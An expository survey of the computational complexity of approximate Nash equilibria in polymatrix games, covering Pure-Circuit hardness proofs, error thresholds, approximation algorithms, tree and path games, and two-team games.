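In every other case, the outputs can be anything. The problem is PPAD-complete with just PURIFY, NOT and AND, but it becomes easy if we weaken the rules. Setting every node to ⊥ is a solution if there is no PURIFY, and setting every node to 1 is a solution if there is no NOT. The problem can also be solved in polynomial time if AND and OR may produce anything whenever one of their inputs is ⊥.

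A tree of PURIFY gates turns one unusable value, ⊥, into outputs that are almost all usable. Each gate passes a ⊥ to at most one of its two branches and passes a 0 or 1 unchanged to both, so a tree with 1,000 outputs has at least 999 that are 0 or 1.

The hardness proof starts from a problem on a grid with $N$ dimensions and $M$ positions in each. A circuit gives every grid point a plus or a minus for each dimension, with a plus at the lowest position and a minus at the highest. The task is to find a group of neighbouring points that includes both signs in every dimension. A Pure-Circuit instance solves this as follows:

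1. Represent a grid point by $M$ bits per dimension, where the number of 1s gives the position. Use PURIFY trees to make $3NM^2$ copies of the point.
2. Calculate the signs of every copy, with 1 for plus and 0 for minus.
3. For each dimension, sort the signs. An AND gate gives the smaller of two bits and an OR gate the larger.
4. Select $M$ widely spaced entries from each sorted list, and use them as the bits of the original point.

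With two dimensions and three positions, there are 54 copies, and at most 6 of them contain ⊥. After sorting, the unreliable signs lie within a block of 6 entries. The circuit selects entries 12, 24 and 36, so at most one of them is ⊥. The original point then has at most one unclear bit per dimension, and all clean copies are neighbours.

Suppose every clean copy had a plus in the same dimension. All the selected bits for that dimension would be 1, which would put the point at the highest position, where the sign must be a minus. The same contradiction arises if every clean copy has a minus. The clean copies therefore include both signs in every dimension, which solves the grid problem.

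### Which errors are still hard

Deligkas and colleagues turn Pure-Circuit into a polymatrix game by making each node a player with two actions, 0 and 1. A player who always plays one action represents that bit, and a player who mixes between them represents ⊥. The players' payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the task is to find an ε-well-supported equilibrium.

In the PURIFY gate, the output players V and W get a positive payoff only when they match the input player U. V gets 1/3 for matching on 0 and 1 for matching on 1, while W gets 1 for matching on 0 and 1/3 for matching on 1. The table shows what they can play if ε is just below 1/3.

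| U's probability of 1 | V's advantage from playing 1 | V plays | W's advantage from playing 1 | W plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1/3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0 | anything | −2/3 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 | −1/3 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | anything |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

Whatever U does, at least one of V and W has to play a single action. If ε were 1/3, both could mix when U plays 0 and 1 equally often, and the gate would fail.

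In the AND gate, the output player earns 1/2 from action 0 for each input player who plays 0, and 1/6 from action 1 for each input player who plays 1. If both play 1, action 1 earns 1/3 and action 0 earns nothing. If one plays 0 and the other plays 1, action 0 earns 1/2 and action 1 earns 1/6. In both cases, the correct action earns 1/3 more than the other.

No pairwise AND gate can have a larger margin. Let $D(a,b)$ be the output player's advantage from action 1 over action 0 when the input players play $a$ and $b$. With pairwise payoffs,

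$$D(0,0) = D(0,1) + D(1,0) - D(1,1).$$

If the margin is $m$, then $D(1,1)$ is at least $m$, and $D(0,1)$ and $D(1,0)$ are at most $-m$, so $D(0,0)$ is at most $-3m$. But payoffs between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1, so $m$ is at most 1/3.

Using these gates, one can prove that finding an ε-well-supported equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every ε below 1/3, even when each player has two actions and at most three neighbours. For two-action games, 1/3 is the exact threshold, since a simple algorithm in the next section finds a 1/3-well-supported equilibrium.

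The hardness threshold is higher when payoffs need not be pairwise. Deng and colleagues recount that finding an ε-well-supported equilibrium of a two-action graphical game is PPAD-hard for every ε below 1. An AND gate in such a game can give a payoff of 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one, a margin of 1.

Deligkas and colleagues also prove that finding an ε-Nash equilibrium, a weaker notion, is hard for every ε below $2\sqrt{73} - 17$, or about 0.088. To do this, they adjust the payoffs of AND and PURIFY and add chains of NOT gates to clean up the outputs. A standard conversion from their result for well-supported equilibria would prove hardness only up to about 0.00136. The true threshold could still be higher than 0.088.

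Other researchers can now use these games to prove that other problems are hard. Anagnostides and colleagues, for example, do this for finding a restricted kind of correlated equilibrium. In their construction, the players' marginal probabilities in such an equilibrium form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original polymatrix game, so finding the correlated equilibrium is at least as hard as finding the approximate Nash equilibrium.

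### The limit of generalized circuits

Deligkas and colleagues also used Pure-Circuit to prove that the generalized circuit problem is PPAD-hard for every ε below 0.1. At the time, the problem was known to be easy only when ε is at least 1/2, because setting every node to 1/2 then satisfies all the gates. In *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) showed that the problem is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time for every constant ε of at least 1/6.

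The hardness proof uses a PURIFY gate built from twelve generalized-circuit gates. The algorithm for $\varepsilon = 1/6$ needs only the values 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 and 5/6. It starts with every node unresolved and updates each node as information about its inputs arrives. No node changes more than three times, so the algorithm finishes quickly. Once the inputs determine a comparison's result, the algorithm fixes that result, and later updates provably never require the opposite one.

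A larger ε does not always make a generalized circuit easier. Suppose a NOT gate has input 0.18 and output 0.5. If ε is 1/6, the input is too large to count as a 0, so any output is acceptable. If ε is 0.2, the input counts as a 0, so the output must be at least 0.8. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos therefore had to treat values of ε above 1/6 separately.

The threshold limits proofs based on generalized circuits, because they have to start with ε below 1/6 and usually lose accuracy when they convert the circuit into a game. Deligkas and colleagues estimate that their bound of 0.1 would have led to only 0.05 for well-supported equilibria of polymatrix games. With the same loss, a proof that starts just below 1/6 would reach about 0.083, far below the 1/3 that they obtained directly from Pure-Circuit.

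### Two-player games with very few wins

Pure-Circuit and polymatrix games also helped settle how sparse a win-lose two-player game can be and still be hard to solve. A two-player game is win-lose if all payoffs are 0 or 1, and $k$-sparse if every row and column of each player's payoff table has at most $k$ non-zero entries. Polynomial-time algorithms already existed for 2-sparse win-lose games, and *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) proved that 3-sparse win-lose games are PPAD-hard when ε is polynomially small.

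Their proof converts Pure-Circuit into a bipartite polymatrix game with payoffs of 0, 1 and 2, then converts that game into a two-player game in which each player represents one side. If each side has $n$ members, each of the two players has $2n$ actions for choosing a member and that member's action, plus $n+2$ actions for the side game that keeps the choices even. Each member's payoff depends on at most two others, so these payoffs add at most two non-zero entries to a row or column. The side game adds at most one more, for a maximum of three.

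At this stage some payoffs are as high as 8. Further conversions reduce them all to 0 or 1 without making the tables less sparse. Batziou and colleagues could not start from the win-lose polymatrix games that Deligkas and colleagues had already proved hard, because a player in those games can receive up to six separate wins, which would have led to a 7-sparse game. The result cannot extend to a constant ε unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, because two-player games with constant sparsity have a polynomial-time approximation scheme.

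## How close to equilibrium can fast algorithms get?

The hardness results don't rule out fast algorithms when the allowed error is large enough. For polymatrix games with any number of players and actions, the best known polynomial-time algorithm finds an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε just above 1/2. If every player has only two actions, ε can be as low as 0.191. The problem is known to be hard only for ε below about 0.088, so a large gap remains.

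### Putting all players on the same scale

An error of 0.1 means little until we fix the scale of the payoffs, because doubling all payoffs also doubles every regret. In a two-player game, each payoff table is usually scaled to range from 0 to 1. With many players, the choice of what to rescale is less obvious.

If every partial payoff lies between 0 and 1, a player with 100 neighbours could have a regret of 100, but a player with one neighbour could have a regret of at most 1. The same ε would therefore be much stricter for the first player. Dividing each player's payoffs by their number of neighbours removes this imbalance but can create another. Suppose a player always gets 0.5 from each of nine neighbours and either 0 or 1 from a tenth. After division, their total payoff lies between 0.45 and 0.55, so their regret is at most 0.1 and any choice satisfies a guarantee of 0.1.

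Deligkas and colleagues avoid both problems by using the highest and lowest totals that each player can earn:

$$U_i = \max_{s_i} \sum_j \max_{s_j} a^{ij}(s_i, s_j), \qquad L_i = \min_{s_i} \sum_j \min_{s_j} a^{ij}(s_i, s_j).$$

Player $i$'s lowest and highest possible total payoffs, $L_i$ and $U_i$, are easy to compute because each neighbour contributes separately. If the player has $d_i$ neighbours, every partial payoff $z$ becomes $(z - L_i/d_i)/(U_i - L_i)$, which makes the lowest total 0 and the highest 1. The divisor must be the same on all of a player's edges, since rescaling one edge alone would change its weight relative to the others. In the game with A, B and C, this method divides A's and B's payoffs by 3 and C's by 2, whereas the first section divided everyone's by 3.

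### Why guarantees weaken in general games

On this scale, every profile is a 1-Nash equilibrium, so an algorithm is useful only if it guarantees an error below 1. In games without pairwise payoffs, the known guarantees get worse with every additional player. Suppose an algorithm can find an ε-Nash equilibrium for $n-1$ players. We can extend it to $n$ players in two steps:

1. Fix the last player at any action and find an ε-Nash equilibrium among the others.
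2. Let the last player keep that action with probability $p$ and otherwise play a best response to the others.

The last player's regret is then at most $p$. Each of the others has regret at most $\varepsilon$ when the last player keeps the original action and at most 1 otherwise, so their regret is at most $p\varepsilon + (1-p)$. The two bounds are equal when $p = 1/(2-\varepsilon)$, so this is the new error.

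A single player can always choose the best action, so starting from one player with no error gives an error of 1/2 for two players, 2/3 for three and $1 - 1/n$ for $n$. Starting from a better two-player algorithm lowers these errors. Deligkas and colleagues started from Tsaknakis and Spirakis's two-player error of 0.3393 and obtained 0.6022 for three players and 0.7153 for four. The two-player error has been about 0.3095 since October 2026, which lowers the other two to about 0.592 and 0.710. The improvement is small when there are many players, and the error is still about 0.894 for ten players and 0.990 for a hundred.

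### Reducing the largest regret step by step

Pairwise payoffs prevent this decline. The algorithm by Deligkas and colleagues finds a $(1/2+\delta)$-Nash equilibrium for any number of players, where $\delta$ can be any positive number up to 1/2. It measures how bad a profile $x$ is by the largest regret,

$$f(x) = \max_i f_i(x),$$

and repeatedly changes the profile in the direction that reduces $f$ fastest.

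Suppose the players move a small fraction of the way from $x$ towards another profile $x'$. Player $i$'s regret then starts to change at the rate

$$\max_k p_i(k, x'_{-i}) - p_i(x_i, x'_{-i}) - p_i(x'_i, x_{-i}) + p_i(x) - f_i(x),$$

where $k$ ranges over $i$'s best responses to $x$. With pairwise payoffs, everything here except the maximum is linear in $x'$. A linear program can represent the maximum by a new variable that must be at least as large as each candidate. It can therefore find the profile $x'$ that minimises the highest of these rates among the players who currently have the largest regret. The full algorithm is:

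1. Choose any profile $x$.
2. Solve the linear program to find $x'$.
3. Move a fraction $\delta/(2+\delta)$ of the way from $x$ to $x'$.
4. Stop if the largest regret is at most $1/2 + \delta$. Otherwise, return to step 2.

In step 2, the program counts every action within $\delta$ of the best as a best response, because such an action could become the best one during the move.

To see why the algorithm can't get stuck too early, consider the profile $\bar x$ in which each player plays a best response to $x$. By definition, $p_i(\bar x_i, x_{-i}) - p_i(x)$ is player $i$'s current regret. If the players move towards $\bar x$, the rate is therefore

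$$\Big[\max_k p_i(k, \bar x_{-i}) - p_i(x_i, \bar x_{-i})\Big] - 2f_i(x) \;\le\; 1 - 2f_i(x).$$

The bracket is a difference between two of player $i$'s payoffs, so it is at most 1. If the largest regret is above $1/2 + \delta$, this rate is below $-2\delta$, and the linear program finds a direction that is at least as good. So the largest regret is at most $1/2 + \delta$ at a stationary point, where no direction reduces it faster than $\delta$.

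The 1/2 comes from two opposing effects. When everyone shifts a small probability $t$ to a best response, a player's own shift removes a share $t$ of the old regret, while the others' shifts replace another share $t$ with a regret of at most 1. The new regret is therefore at most about $(1-2t)f + t$, which is below $f$ whenever $f$ is above 1/2. In a polymatrix game, only the others' individual probabilities matter, so all their shifts can be treated as one joint shift. In a general game, the shifts of the $n-1$ opponents would count separately, and the same argument would guarantee only $1 - 1/n$.

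In the example with A, B and C, all three players have a rescaled regret of 1 at the profile (0,1,0). The linear program gives the direction towards (1,0,1). After the players have moved a fraction $t \le 1/2$ of the way, each has a regret of $(1-t)(1-2t)$. With $\delta = 0.1$, each step covers 1/21 of the remaining distance. The largest regret falls to 0.86, 0.74, 0.63 and then 0.53, so the algorithm stops after four steps. The steps need to be small here because moving all the way to (1,0,1) would give every player a regret of 1 again.

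In general, each step reduces the largest regret by at least half the square of the step fraction. The algorithm therefore takes at most $(2+\delta)^2/\delta^2$ steps, which is 441 for $\delta = 0.1$ and 40,401 for $\delta = 0.01$.

Tsaknakis and Spirakis's two-player algorithm, which inspired this one, has a better guarantee because it keeps the two players' regrets equal and can adjust the final profile. Deligkas and colleagues found no obvious way to equalise the regrets of many players, and a similar final adjustment could take exponential time. They left open whether a better guarantee is possible for polymatrix games with a fixed number of players, such as three.

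### Two actions per player

A simpler method works when every player has two actions. Let $D_i$ be player $i$'s advantage from playing 1 instead of 0. It is linear in the others' probabilities and lies between $-1$ and 1. In their paper on Pure-Circuit, Deligkas and colleagues use it to find a 1/3-well-supported equilibrium:

1. Look for a player with an action that is always within 1/3 of the best, whatever the others do. Fix the player at that action, update the other players' payoffs, and repeat until there is no such player left.
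2. Let every remaining player choose 0 or 1 with equal probability.

The players from step 1 satisfy the condition whatever happens later. For each of the others, the highest possible value of $D_i$ is above 1/3 and the lowest is below $-1/3$. Each neighbour contributes separately to $D_i$, so switching every neighbour's action turns the profile that gives the highest value into one that gives the lowest. When every neighbour plays each action with probability 1/2, $D_i$ is the average of these two values. It is therefore at least $(-1 + 1/3)/2 = -1/3$ and at most 1/3, so both actions are acceptable.

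For example, a player whose advantage from action 1 ranges from $-0.3$ to 1 always plays that action. If the range is from $-0.4$ to 1, the player mixes, and the advantage is 0.3 when the others mix too. The hardness result in the previous section rules out a better guarantee unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm.

An ε-Nash equilibrium allows a lower ε, because a player who mixes equally uses the worse action only half the time. If we replace the threshold of 1/3 in step 1 with 1/5, the remaining players' advantages lie between $-2/5$ and $2/5$, so their regrets are at most half of $2/5$, or $1/5$. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos credit the 1/5 guarantee to tutorial slides that Melissourgos presented in 2023.

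In October 2026, they reduced the error to 0.191. In their method, each player chooses action 1 with a probability of $p$, 1/2 or $1-p$, where $p = 0.191$. In terms of the game, it works like this:

1. Treat every player as undecided, with an unknown probability between $p$ and $1-p$.
2. If a player's advantage has the same sign for all the probabilities that the undecided players might use, let that player choose the better action with probability $1-p$. Repeat until no more players can decide.
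3. Let the undecided players mix equally.

A player who has decided uses the worse action with probability $p$ and therefore has a regret of at most $p$. For an undecided player, let $c$ be the advantage when all undecided opponents mix equally. Let $s$ be the largest change in this advantage that those opponents could cause if they could use any probabilities. Advantages lie between $-1$ and 1, so $|c| + s \le 1$. If the opponents stay between $p$ and $1-p$, they can change the advantage by at most $(1-2p)s$. The player is undecided because this is enough to reverse the sign or bring the advantage to zero, so $|c| \le (1-2p)s$. Combining the two inequalities gives

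$$\text{regret} = \frac{|c|}{2} \le \frac{1-2p}{4(1-p)}.$$

This bound equals $p$ when $p = (3 - \sqrt5)/4 \approx 0.19098$. The decided players lose some payoff by playing the worse action with this small probability, but doing so brings the undecided players closer to indifference. With $p = 0$, the bound for undecided players would be 1/4. The 0.191 guarantee also holds for two-player Bayesian games with two actions per type.

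These results depend on pairwise payoffs. In any two-action game, every player's regret is at most 1/2 if they all play each action with equal probability. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2020), in *Path Polymatrix Games Are PPAD-Hard*, note that it is PPAD-hard to guarantee a regret bound of any constant below 1/2 in two-action graphical games, where a player's payoff can depend in any way on the combination of neighbours' actions.

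### The remaining gaps

The table shows the errors that polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee and the errors at which the problem is known to be PPAD-hard. For two players, the quasi-polynomial-time algorithm from the previous section makes hardness at a constant error unlikely.

| Game | Type of equilibrium | Guaranteed error | PPAD-hard for every constant below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymatrix, any number of actions | ε-Nash | 1/2 + δ | about 0.088 |
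| Polymatrix, any number of actions | ε-well-supported | 1 (trivial) | 1/3 |
| Polymatrix, two actions | ε-Nash | 0.191 | about 0.088 |
| Polymatrix, two actions | ε-well-supported | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Graphical, two actions | ε-Nash | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two players, any number of actions | ε-Nash | about 0.3095 | none known |

The widest gap is for well-supported equilibria with more than two actions, where nobody has improved on the trivial guarantee. In the Pure-Circuit paper, Deligkas and colleagues expect narrowing this gap from either side to require significantly new ideas.

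### Trees and paths

The games in the hardness proofs have interaction graphs with loops. If the graph is a tree, dynamic programming can find much better approximations. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Tree Polymatrix Games* (Barman, Ligett and Piliouras, 2016) and *FPTAS for Mixed-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Tree Graphical Games and Their Generalizations* (Ortiz and Irfan, 2016) both use this approach.

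The algorithm chooses one player as the root, so that every other player has one parent and possibly some children. It limits the players to a finite set of mixed strategies, such as those with probabilities in steps of 0.01. Starting from the leaves, it records which pairs of strategies for a player and their parent are acceptable. A pair is acceptable if everyone below the player can choose strategies that keep regret at or below ε for everyone in that branch, including the player. Branches affect each other only through the player who connects them, so the algorithm can handle them separately. Once it finds an acceptable strategy for the root, it works back down the tree and fills in the other players' strategies.

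Players with many neighbours are difficult to handle because the neighbours' strategies can combine in so many ways. Suppose a central player has 20 neighbours and wins 1 from each of them by matching, while each neighbour wins 1 by differing. If all probabilities are multiples of 1/4, the neighbours have $5^{20}$ combinations of strategies, about 95 trillion. But the central player's payoffs depend only on the sum of the neighbours' probabilities, which has 81 possible values, so the algorithm can add one neighbour at a time and store only which sums are possible. When the central player plays both strategies with equal probability, every neighbour is indifferent, so all 81 sums are possible. The algorithm picks a sum of 10, which makes the central player indifferent too.

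The sums don't usually fall on such a convenient grid, so Ortiz and Irfan round the payoffs as well as the probabilities. They prove that with a fine enough grid, the profile nearest to any exact equilibrium passes the tests, so the algorithm always finds a solution. For $n$ players with $m$ actions and at most $k$ neighbours each, it takes time

$$n\left(\frac{mk}{\varepsilon}\right)^{O(m)}.$$

For a fixed number of actions, this running time is polynomial in $n$, $k$ and $1/\varepsilon$, which makes the algorithm a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS). The running times of earlier algorithms for trees grew exponentially with $k$.

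Barman and colleagues also allow many actions, but their algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time. They limit each player to mixed strategies that choose uniformly from a short list of actions, possibly with repeats. When a player has many children, a linear program and random sampling help find suitable strategies for them. They also require each partial payoff to be small if the player has many neighbours. An FPTAS for any number of actions is unlikely, because it would also work for two-player games, which are trees with a single edge.

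Exact equilibria are still hard to find on trees. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani prove that the problem is PPAD-hard with 20 actions per player. They start with a circuit that computes a function from a square to itself, for which it is PPAD-hard to find a fixed point. Earlier proofs used a separate player for each gate, and the connections between the gates formed loops. In the new proof, a single player represents all the values at one level of the circuit:

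1. Pack many bits into the digits of a single number, so that each level of the circuit has only eight values.
2. Add two values per level to carry the circuit's output back to its input.
3. Represent each of the ten values by a pair of actions. Each pair has a total probability of 0.1, and the probability of its first action is the value.
4. Between neighbouring levels, add a player whose payoffs force the values to follow the circuit's rules.
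5. Attach a partner to each of these players, including those in step 4. The partner earns a large amount by guessing which pair of actions the player will use, so the player has to use all ten pairs equally often.

Ten pairs make 20 actions. The graph is a path with one extra player attached to each player on the path, so it has no loops. Values return from the output to the input along the same edges that carry values forward.

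To turn this tree into a path, the proof combines each player on the original path with the partner of the next player. The combined player chooses one action for each role, which gives $20 \times 20 = 400$ actions. Its payoff is the sum of the payoffs from the two roles, so it does best by choosing the best action for each role separately. Finding an exact equilibrium is therefore PPAD-hard even on a path when players have 400 actions.

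This is consistent with the FPTAS because the construction needs extreme precision. Reading 100 bits packed into one number requires an accuracy of about $2^{-100}$, and the running time of the FPTAS grows with $1/\varepsilon$.

Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg's algorithm from the previous section finds exact equilibria on paths when each player has two actions. Littman, Kearns and Singh published an algorithm for two-action trees in 2001, but Elkind and colleagues found that it does not work and that the natural fix takes exponential time. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani leave open whether two-action trees are easy, and how many actions, between two and 400, make paths hard.

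### Satisfying most players

We can also relax the problem by letting a small share of the players have large regrets, as long as all the others are close to a best response. The hardness proofs in the previous section do not rule out a fast algorithm for this. In the game built from Pure-Circuit, for example, every loop passes through the relatively few players who represent the grid point. If we fix those players at arbitrary actions and let everyone else choose a best response in order, only the fixed players might want to switch.

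In 2016, Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured that satisfying most players can also be hard. Their PCP-for-PPAD conjecture says that, for some constants ε and δ above zero, it is PPAD-hard to find values for a generalized circuit that satisfy all but a share δ of its gates to within ε. The conjecture is named after the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proofs") theorem, which implies that for some problems it is NP-hard even to satisfy nearly all of the constraints.

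In *The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture*, a preprint released on 6 October 2026, OpenAI reports a proof of the conjecture generated with one of its models. The reduction is quasilinear, so the circuit would be only slightly larger than the problem it encodes. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos cite the preprint but still treat the result as a conjecture. Other researchers have derived hardness results for market equilibria that depend on the conjecture being true.

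If the conjecture is true, then for some constant share of players in a polymatrix game, satisfying the equilibrium condition for all but that share is PPAD-hard. This would hold for two actions per player and the well-supported condition with any constant ε below 1/3. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos cite an earlier result that the conjecture holds exactly when, for some constant δ, satisfying all but a share δ of the gates in Pure-Circuit is PPAD-hard even if every node feeds into only one gate. This hardness would carry over to polymatrix games because the players at a gate's output enforce it, so each player who violates the equilibrium condition can spoil at most one gate.

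That share may be very small, and Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos note that proving hardness for a specific value is still an open problem. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that satisfies nearly 3/4 of the players in large polymatrix games, if the number of actions is fixed and at most two others affect each player's payoff. A player may still affect any number of others. The algorithm has four steps:

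1. Draw an arrow from each player to everyone whose payoff they affect.
2. Choose a set of players whose removal leaves only small groups, with no loops of arrows between different groups.
3. Fix the removed players at arbitrary actions.
4. Find an exact equilibrium within each group, starting with the groups that no unsolved group affects.

A later group can't affect an earlier one, so only the removed players might want to switch. Each group has at most about $\log_2 n$ players, so the algorithm can try every choice of which actions each player uses and solve a linear program for each choice.

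Simon and Apt's triangle is a small example of this. If we fix agent 1 at $t_1$, agent 2's best response is to copy agent 1, and agent 3's is then to follow its own source. Agent 1 would gain by switching, but the other two agents and all three sources are playing best responses.

The main difficulty is to show that removing few players is enough. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos prove that, to leave groups of at most $\lambda$ players, the algorithm needs to remove at most

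$$\frac{n_2}{4} + \frac{4n}{\lambda + 1}$$

of them, where $n_2$ is the number of players whom exactly two others affect. The first term is at most a quarter of all players. The second becomes negligible as the groups get larger, but this happens very slowly. With a million players, $\lambda$ is 19, so the guarantee covers only 55% of them. Reaching 71% would take about $2^{99}$ players.

The same method limits how large δ can be in the conjecture and in its Pure-Circuit version. When every node feeds into only one gate, a Pure-Circuit instance has equal numbers of two-input gates and PURIFY gates, which have two outputs. At most half of the gates therefore have two inputs, and it is enough to remove about a quarter of those, or at most about 1/8 of all gates. A polynomial-time algorithm can then satisfy all but a share δ of the gates for any constant δ above 1/8.

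More than half of the gates in a generalized circuit may have two inputs, but setting every non-constant node to 0 satisfies all of those gates. If two-input gates make up more than 4/5 of the circuit, this assignment leaves fewer than 1/5 of all gates unsatisfied. Otherwise, removing a quarter of the two-input gates affects at most 1/5 of all gates. Either way, the problem is easy for every constant δ above 1/5.

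## What happens when two teams face each other?

In a two-team polymatrix game, the players are split into teams X and Y. Each edge within a team is a coordination game, and each edge between the teams is a zero-sum game. Teammates want the same outcome, but each chooses and randomises alone, much as partners do in bridge.

Suppose A and B form team X, C and D form team Y, and each player chooses 0 or 1:

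- A and B each earn 4 if they match.
- C and D each earn 3 if they match.
- A wins 1 from C if they match, and loses 1 to C otherwise.
- B wins 1 from D if they match, and loses 1 to D otherwise.

If all four play 0, A and B earn 5 each and C and D earn 2 each. C and D would earn 4 each if both switched to 1, but either would earn only 1 by switching alone. The profile is therefore an equilibrium, although a poor one for team Y. If each team could act as a single player, the game would reduce to a two-player zero-sum game, and C and D would switch together.

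The linear program for zero-sum games no longer applies, because it requires the players' actual payoffs to add up to zero. Here they add up to 8 times the probability that A and B match, plus 6 times the probability that C and D match.

Running the program anyway can give a wrong answer. Suppose A and B also each earned 10 whenever B plays 0. B would then play 0 in every equilibrium, because playing 1 could gain B at most 6 elsewhere. But B always plays 1 in the program's solution, because switching B from 0 to 1 lowers A's best-response payoff by at least 6 and raises D's by at most 2.

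### Mixing the two kinds of edge freely

Cai and Daskalakis proved in 2011 that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete when there are no teams and each edge can be either a zero-sum game or a coordination game. These games are therefore as hard to solve as polymatrix games in general.

Their proof starts from the fact that every two-player game is the sum of a coordination game and a zero-sum game. If $u$ earns 5 and $v$ earns 1, for instance, both earn 3 in the coordination part, and $u$ wins 2 from $v$ in the zero-sum part. Two parallel edges could therefore reproduce any two-player game, but a polymatrix game allows only one edge between two players. Cai and Daskalakis get around this by replacing each player $u$ with twins $u_0$ and $u_1$ and a checker:

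1. $u_0$ and $v_0$ play the coordination part of the original game, and so do $u_1$ and $v_1$.
2. $u_0$ and $v_1$ play the zero-sum part, and so do $u_1$ and $v_0$.
3. The checker plays for high stakes against both twins. If $u_0$ plays 0 more often than $u_1$, the checker's best response makes $u_0$ want to play 1 and $u_1$ want to play 0.

The twins must therefore use the same mixed strategy in equilibrium. Each twin of $u$ then earns the coordination part from one twin of $v$ and the zero-sum part from the other, and the two parts add up to $u$'s original payoff.

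The new players also form three teams: the $u_0$ players, the $u_1$ players, and the checkers. All edges within a team are coordination edges and all edges between teams are zero-sum, so the problem is PPAD-complete even with three teams. The case of two teams remained open until 2026.

### CLS and games with only coordination edges

Many optimisation methods use gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the variables in the direction that lowers a function fastest. If all variables must stay between 0 and 1, the method can stop only at a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point. At such a point, the function's slope in each variable is zero, unless the variable is at 0 or 1 and only a move past that limit would lower the function. For example, $x - x^2$ has KKT points at 0, 1/2 and 1. The point 1/2 counts because the slope there is zero, even though it is the function's maximum.

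In a game where each player has two actions, 0 and 1, and every edge is a coordination game, the equilibria are exactly the KKT points of $-\Phi$, where $\Phi$ is the expected sum of the edge payoffs. This is because the derivative of $\Phi$ with respect to a player's probability of playing 1 equals how much more that player expects to get from playing 1 than from playing 0.

Such a game has an equilibrium for two separate reasons. Improving switches must eventually stop, which puts the problem of finding an equilibrium in PLS, and Nash's fixed-point argument puts it in PPAD. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou introduced the class CLS (continuous local search) in 2011 to study problems with both guarantees. Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani later proved that CLS contains exactly the problems in both PPAD and PLS.

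Finding a pure equilibrium of a coordination-only game is PLS-complete, but finding any equilibrium, mixed or pure, is easier. Cai and Daskalakis thought this easier problem might be tractable because it is in both PLS and PPAD. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* that it is CLS-complete, even with two actions per player.

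They started from a result by Fearnley and colleagues in *The Complexity of Computing KKT Solutions of Quadratic Programs* (2023), that finding a KKT point of a quadratic polynomial is CLS-complete. That proof needs squared variables, which $\Phi$ cannot contain because no player plays against themselves. Replacing $x^2$ with the product of two copies of $x$ is not enough, because the copies might take different values. A deeper obstacle is that a coordination-only game always has a pure equilibrium, where every variable is 0 or 1, whereas the only KKT point of $x^2 - x$ is 1/2.

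The proof overcomes this by encoding the original problem twice and adding control variables. If a control variable lies strictly between 0 and 1, the corresponding copies agree and give a KKT point of the original polynomial. If all the control variables are 0 or 1, their values form a solution to a step-by-step search problem, which also gives a KKT point.

This hardness concerns exact equilibria of games whose payoffs can have many digits. Improving switches still end quickly if players ignore small gains or if all payoffs are small whole numbers. But Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Ioannidis proved in *The Complexity of KKT Points of Quadratic Programs with Polynomially-Bounded Coefficients* (2026) that the quadratic problem, which allows squared variables, stays CLS-complete even when all coefficients are small whole numbers.

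### Opponents who do not interact

Now suppose team X has internal edges but the members of team Y, the adversaries, have none among themselves. Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan (2024) proved in *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* that finding an equilibrium of such a game is CLS-complete.

To show that the problem is in CLS, they give all members of a team the same payoff. Let $\Phi_X(x)$ be the expected sum of team X's internal edge payoffs, and let $p_j(y_j, x)$ be what adversary $j$ expects to win from team X. Every adversary now receives

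$$U(x, y) = -\Phi_X(x) + \sum_{j \in Y} p_j(y_j, x),$$

and every member of X receives $-U$. Nobody's incentives change, because each player's payoff changes only by terms that the player cannot affect. Team X wants $U$ to be small and team Y wants it to be large, so the game becomes the min-max problem

$$\min_x \max_y U(x, y).$$

With $x$ fixed, each adversary maximises a separate term that is linear in their own probabilities. The inner maximisation is therefore a linear program, and duality turns it into a minimisation:

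$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise} \quad & -\Phi_X(x) + \sum_{j \in Y} \gamma_j \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \gamma_j \ge p_j(s_j, x) \quad \text{for every adversary } j \text{ and action } s_j.
\end{aligned}$$

The problem no longer contains the adversaries' strategies, but we can recover them from any KKT point. Each constraint has a multiplier, a non-negative number that measures how strongly the constraint binds. Under the KKT conditions, each adversary's multipliers add up to 1, so they form a mixed strategy. Only constraints that hold with equality can have positive multipliers, so each adversary uses only best responses. The remaining conditions imply that each member of X also plays a best response.

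In the example, removing the edge between C and D makes the adversaries independent. Let $\alpha$ be A's probability of playing 0 minus the probability of playing 1, and let $\beta$ be the same for B. The most that C can expect to win is $|\alpha|$, and the most that D can expect is $|\beta|$. The problem is then to minimise

$$-2 - 2\alpha\beta + |\alpha| + |\beta|.$$

Its five KKT points correspond to the five equilibria of the game:

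| A and B each play 1 with probability | C and D each play 1 with probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 1/4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | −2 |
| 3/4 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 |

The points with value −1.5 are equilibria because neither A nor B can gain by moving alone. For example, if B plays 1 with probability 1/4 and C always plays 1, A expects $3 - 1 = 2$ from action 0 and $1 + 1 = 2$ from action 1. These points are not minima, though, because A and B could lower the value by moving together in either direction.

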